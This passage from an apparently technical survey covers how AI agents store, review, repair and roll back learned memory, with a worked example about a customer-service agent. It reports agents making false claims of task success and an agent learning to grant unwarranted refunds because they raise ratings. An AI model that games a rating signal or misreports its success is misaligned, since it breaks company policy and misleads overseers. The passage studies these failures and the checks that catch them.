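| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

ANCHOR did better than the fixed prompt for every model, though three of the five models that had lost resistance did not fully regain it. Scores on coding and mathematics changed by less than 2 points. Removing the supervisor's feedback on test results did more damage than removing any other kind of feedback, so the supervisor seems to have been most useful when it had outside evidence.

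Supervision lengthened each training step by at most 16%, and most of the benefit remained when the supervisor reviewed only 30% to 40% of the material. But nobody has shown that a frozen model that learns from notes would see the same gains. The supervisor also came from the same Qwen family as the models it reviewed, so it may have missed some of the same errors they did.

### Restoring an earlier version

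To undo a change, the builder needs a copy of the memory from before the change. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that permanently keeps every revision of an entry and marks the active one with a movable label. Normal retrieval skips the outdated revisions, but an auditor can still read them.

One run of Recuris illustrates why old versions are worth keeping. The agent solved 71.5% of the final tasks with the second version of its memory but only 63.4% with the last, a drop slightly larger than the margin of error between two runs with identical memory. Over eight accepted patches, Recuris added 51 skills, revised two and removed none. With that many additions, restoring an earlier version whole is much quicker than searching for the skill at fault.

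Restoring everything to an earlier version also discards the good entries added since, and it can't reverse what the agent did in the meantime, such as paying a refund. Checking such actions beforehand is much more useful. Yu and colleagues found that removing a review of each action before it ran lowered scores by 13.5 points on simulated airline tasks. Auditing the agent's claims afterwards made no measurable difference, although the audit rejected 172 false claims of success.

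### Why deleting an entry may not remove its influence

Suppose the date-format agent stores the overly broad lesson "dates at this company put the day first". A week later, with that lesson in its context, it writes a guide to reading supplier files and then a skill based on the guide. Deleting the lesson doesn't change the guide or the skill, and both still contain the day-first rule.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, measured how often agents keep using information derived from invalid memories. They deleted or corrected items in agents' memories, or changed a tool that the items relied on, then tracked everything derived from those items. Under six existing memory systems, 70% to 94% of the affected items remained available, and more than 92% of the agents' later actions still used invalid information. None of the six systems was designed to trace such dependencies.

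The MemoRepair method starts from a record of which entries influenced which. It first withdraws the bad entry and all its descendants, so the agent can't use them during the repair. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence and tests each replacement. An entry returns only if it passes and any rebuilt entries it depends on have also passed.

If the records are complete, no affected entry stays in use, because MemoRepair withdraws them all at the start, but many are never restored. After deletions, it restored 22% of the potentially repairable entries on one benchmark and 5% on the other, because the evidence for the rest was gone. After corrections, which supply new evidence, it restored 45% and 33%.

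The method depends heavily on complete records. When 1% of the links were missing, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, and when 5% were missing, 61.8% did. One lost link can hide a whole chain of later entries. The method also depends on how replacements are tested. Checking only that earlier tasks still worked let through 29.8% of faulty replacements, and checking only their format let through 88.6%.

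Ameur and colleagues show how an agent's writing habits affect the amount it loses. If each source has a chance $p$ of being deleted, and an entry drew on $f$ sources, the entry survives with probability

$$(1-p)^f$$

If 1% of all conversation turns are deleted, an entry that drew on four turns has a $0.99^4 \approx 96\%$ chance of surviving. For an entry that drew on 147 turns, directly or through earlier summaries, the chance is about 23%. In the experiment, deleting 1% of turns removed 3.8% of the entries written from four-turn windows and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions. The short windows did not make the agent's answers worse. So an agent that writes each lesson from a small amount of material will be much easier to correct.

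When the entry contains private information, copies in storage matter too. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source memory system, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. In tests with planted secrets, someone holding all the stored files and the current encryption keys could recover 70 of 71 after an ordinary deletion. Giving every entry its own key and destroying the keys of deleted entries still left 67 recoverable from entries derived from the deleted ones. The researchers instead calculate each entry's key from the keys of its parents, so destroying one key makes all the descendants unreadable, including those in backups. With this method, none of the secrets was recoverable. It can't remove a fact that the user also mentioned in another message or that someone had already copied elsewhere.

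### One lesson from proposal to rollback

In this invented review, a company's customer-service agent has handled 100 complaints and proposes a lesson:

> Offer a refund early; ratings improve.

The lesson's record points to 12 conversations in which the agent offered a refund in its first reply. Their average rating was 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the other 88, so the claim about ratings is true of these conversations.

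The reviewer looks up the 12 orders. In nine, the item had arrived damaged or not at all, and the company's policy entitled the customer to a refund. In the other three, the customer had changed their mind after the return period. All three of these customers gave the agent five stars, as people tend to when they get a refund they weren't owed. Ratings don't measure whether a refund was due, so the reviewer checks this in the order records, which neither the agent nor the customer writes.

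The nine justified cases support a narrower lesson:

> If the order record shows that the item was damaged or lost, offer a refund in the first reply. Otherwise, do not offer a refund unless the customer asks, and then follow the refund policy.

The software will load this lesson only for orders marked as damaged or lost. The lesson can't enforce the policy, so the payment system also holds any refund that breaks the policy until a person approves it.

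For the regression test, the reviewer picks 60 past complaints that played no part in the lesson. A simulated customer replays each one three times with each version of the memory, which makes 540 conversations. The order records and the policy determine which responses are correct, and a version handles a complaint correctly if the agent gets it right in at least two of the three replays.

| Type of complaint | Number | No lesson | Original lesson | Narrower lesson |
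|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Refund not due | 20 | 19 | 8 | 18 |
| Unrelated to refunds | 20 | 19 | 16 | 19 |

The original lesson fails badly. With the narrower one, the agent handles 57 complaints correctly, compared with 55 without any lesson. That difference could easily be chance, so the test shows only that the new lesson does no obvious harm. The reviewer reruns the complaint that went from right to wrong, finds that the agent gets it wrong about as often without the lesson as with it, and accepts the lesson on trial.

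Before the lesson goes live, the reviewer saves a copy of the memory and writes down a rollback rule. Each week someone will check 50 randomly chosen refunds against the original evidence, such as customers' photographs. If six or more are unjustified, the company will restore the saved copy. Until now, about 4% of refunds have been unjustified. At that rate, the rule would trigger a needless rollback in about 1.4% of weeks. If the rate rose to 20%, each weekly check would have a 95% chance of triggering a rollback.

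In the fifth week, eight of the 50 refunds are unjustified. The warehouse has started marking items as damaged when only the packaging is scratched, so the lesson now loads for customers whose goods are fine. The policy check in the payment system relies on the same mark, so it did not block these refunds.

The company restores the saved copy, which also removes everything the agent has learned in the past five weeks. It then uses the record of parents to find which of those entries can return. For most of them, the refund lesson was not in the agent's context when it wrote them or any entries they were based on, so the company restores them after a regression test. It leaves out "for scratched goods, apologise and refund at once", which the agent wrote in the third week with the refund lesson in its context. Deleting only the refund lesson would have left that entry active.

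The refunds already paid can't be recovered. The high ratings they earned are still in the logs, so the reviewer marks those conversations as unusable for new lessons. Otherwise the agent could learn from them that early refunds improve ratings.
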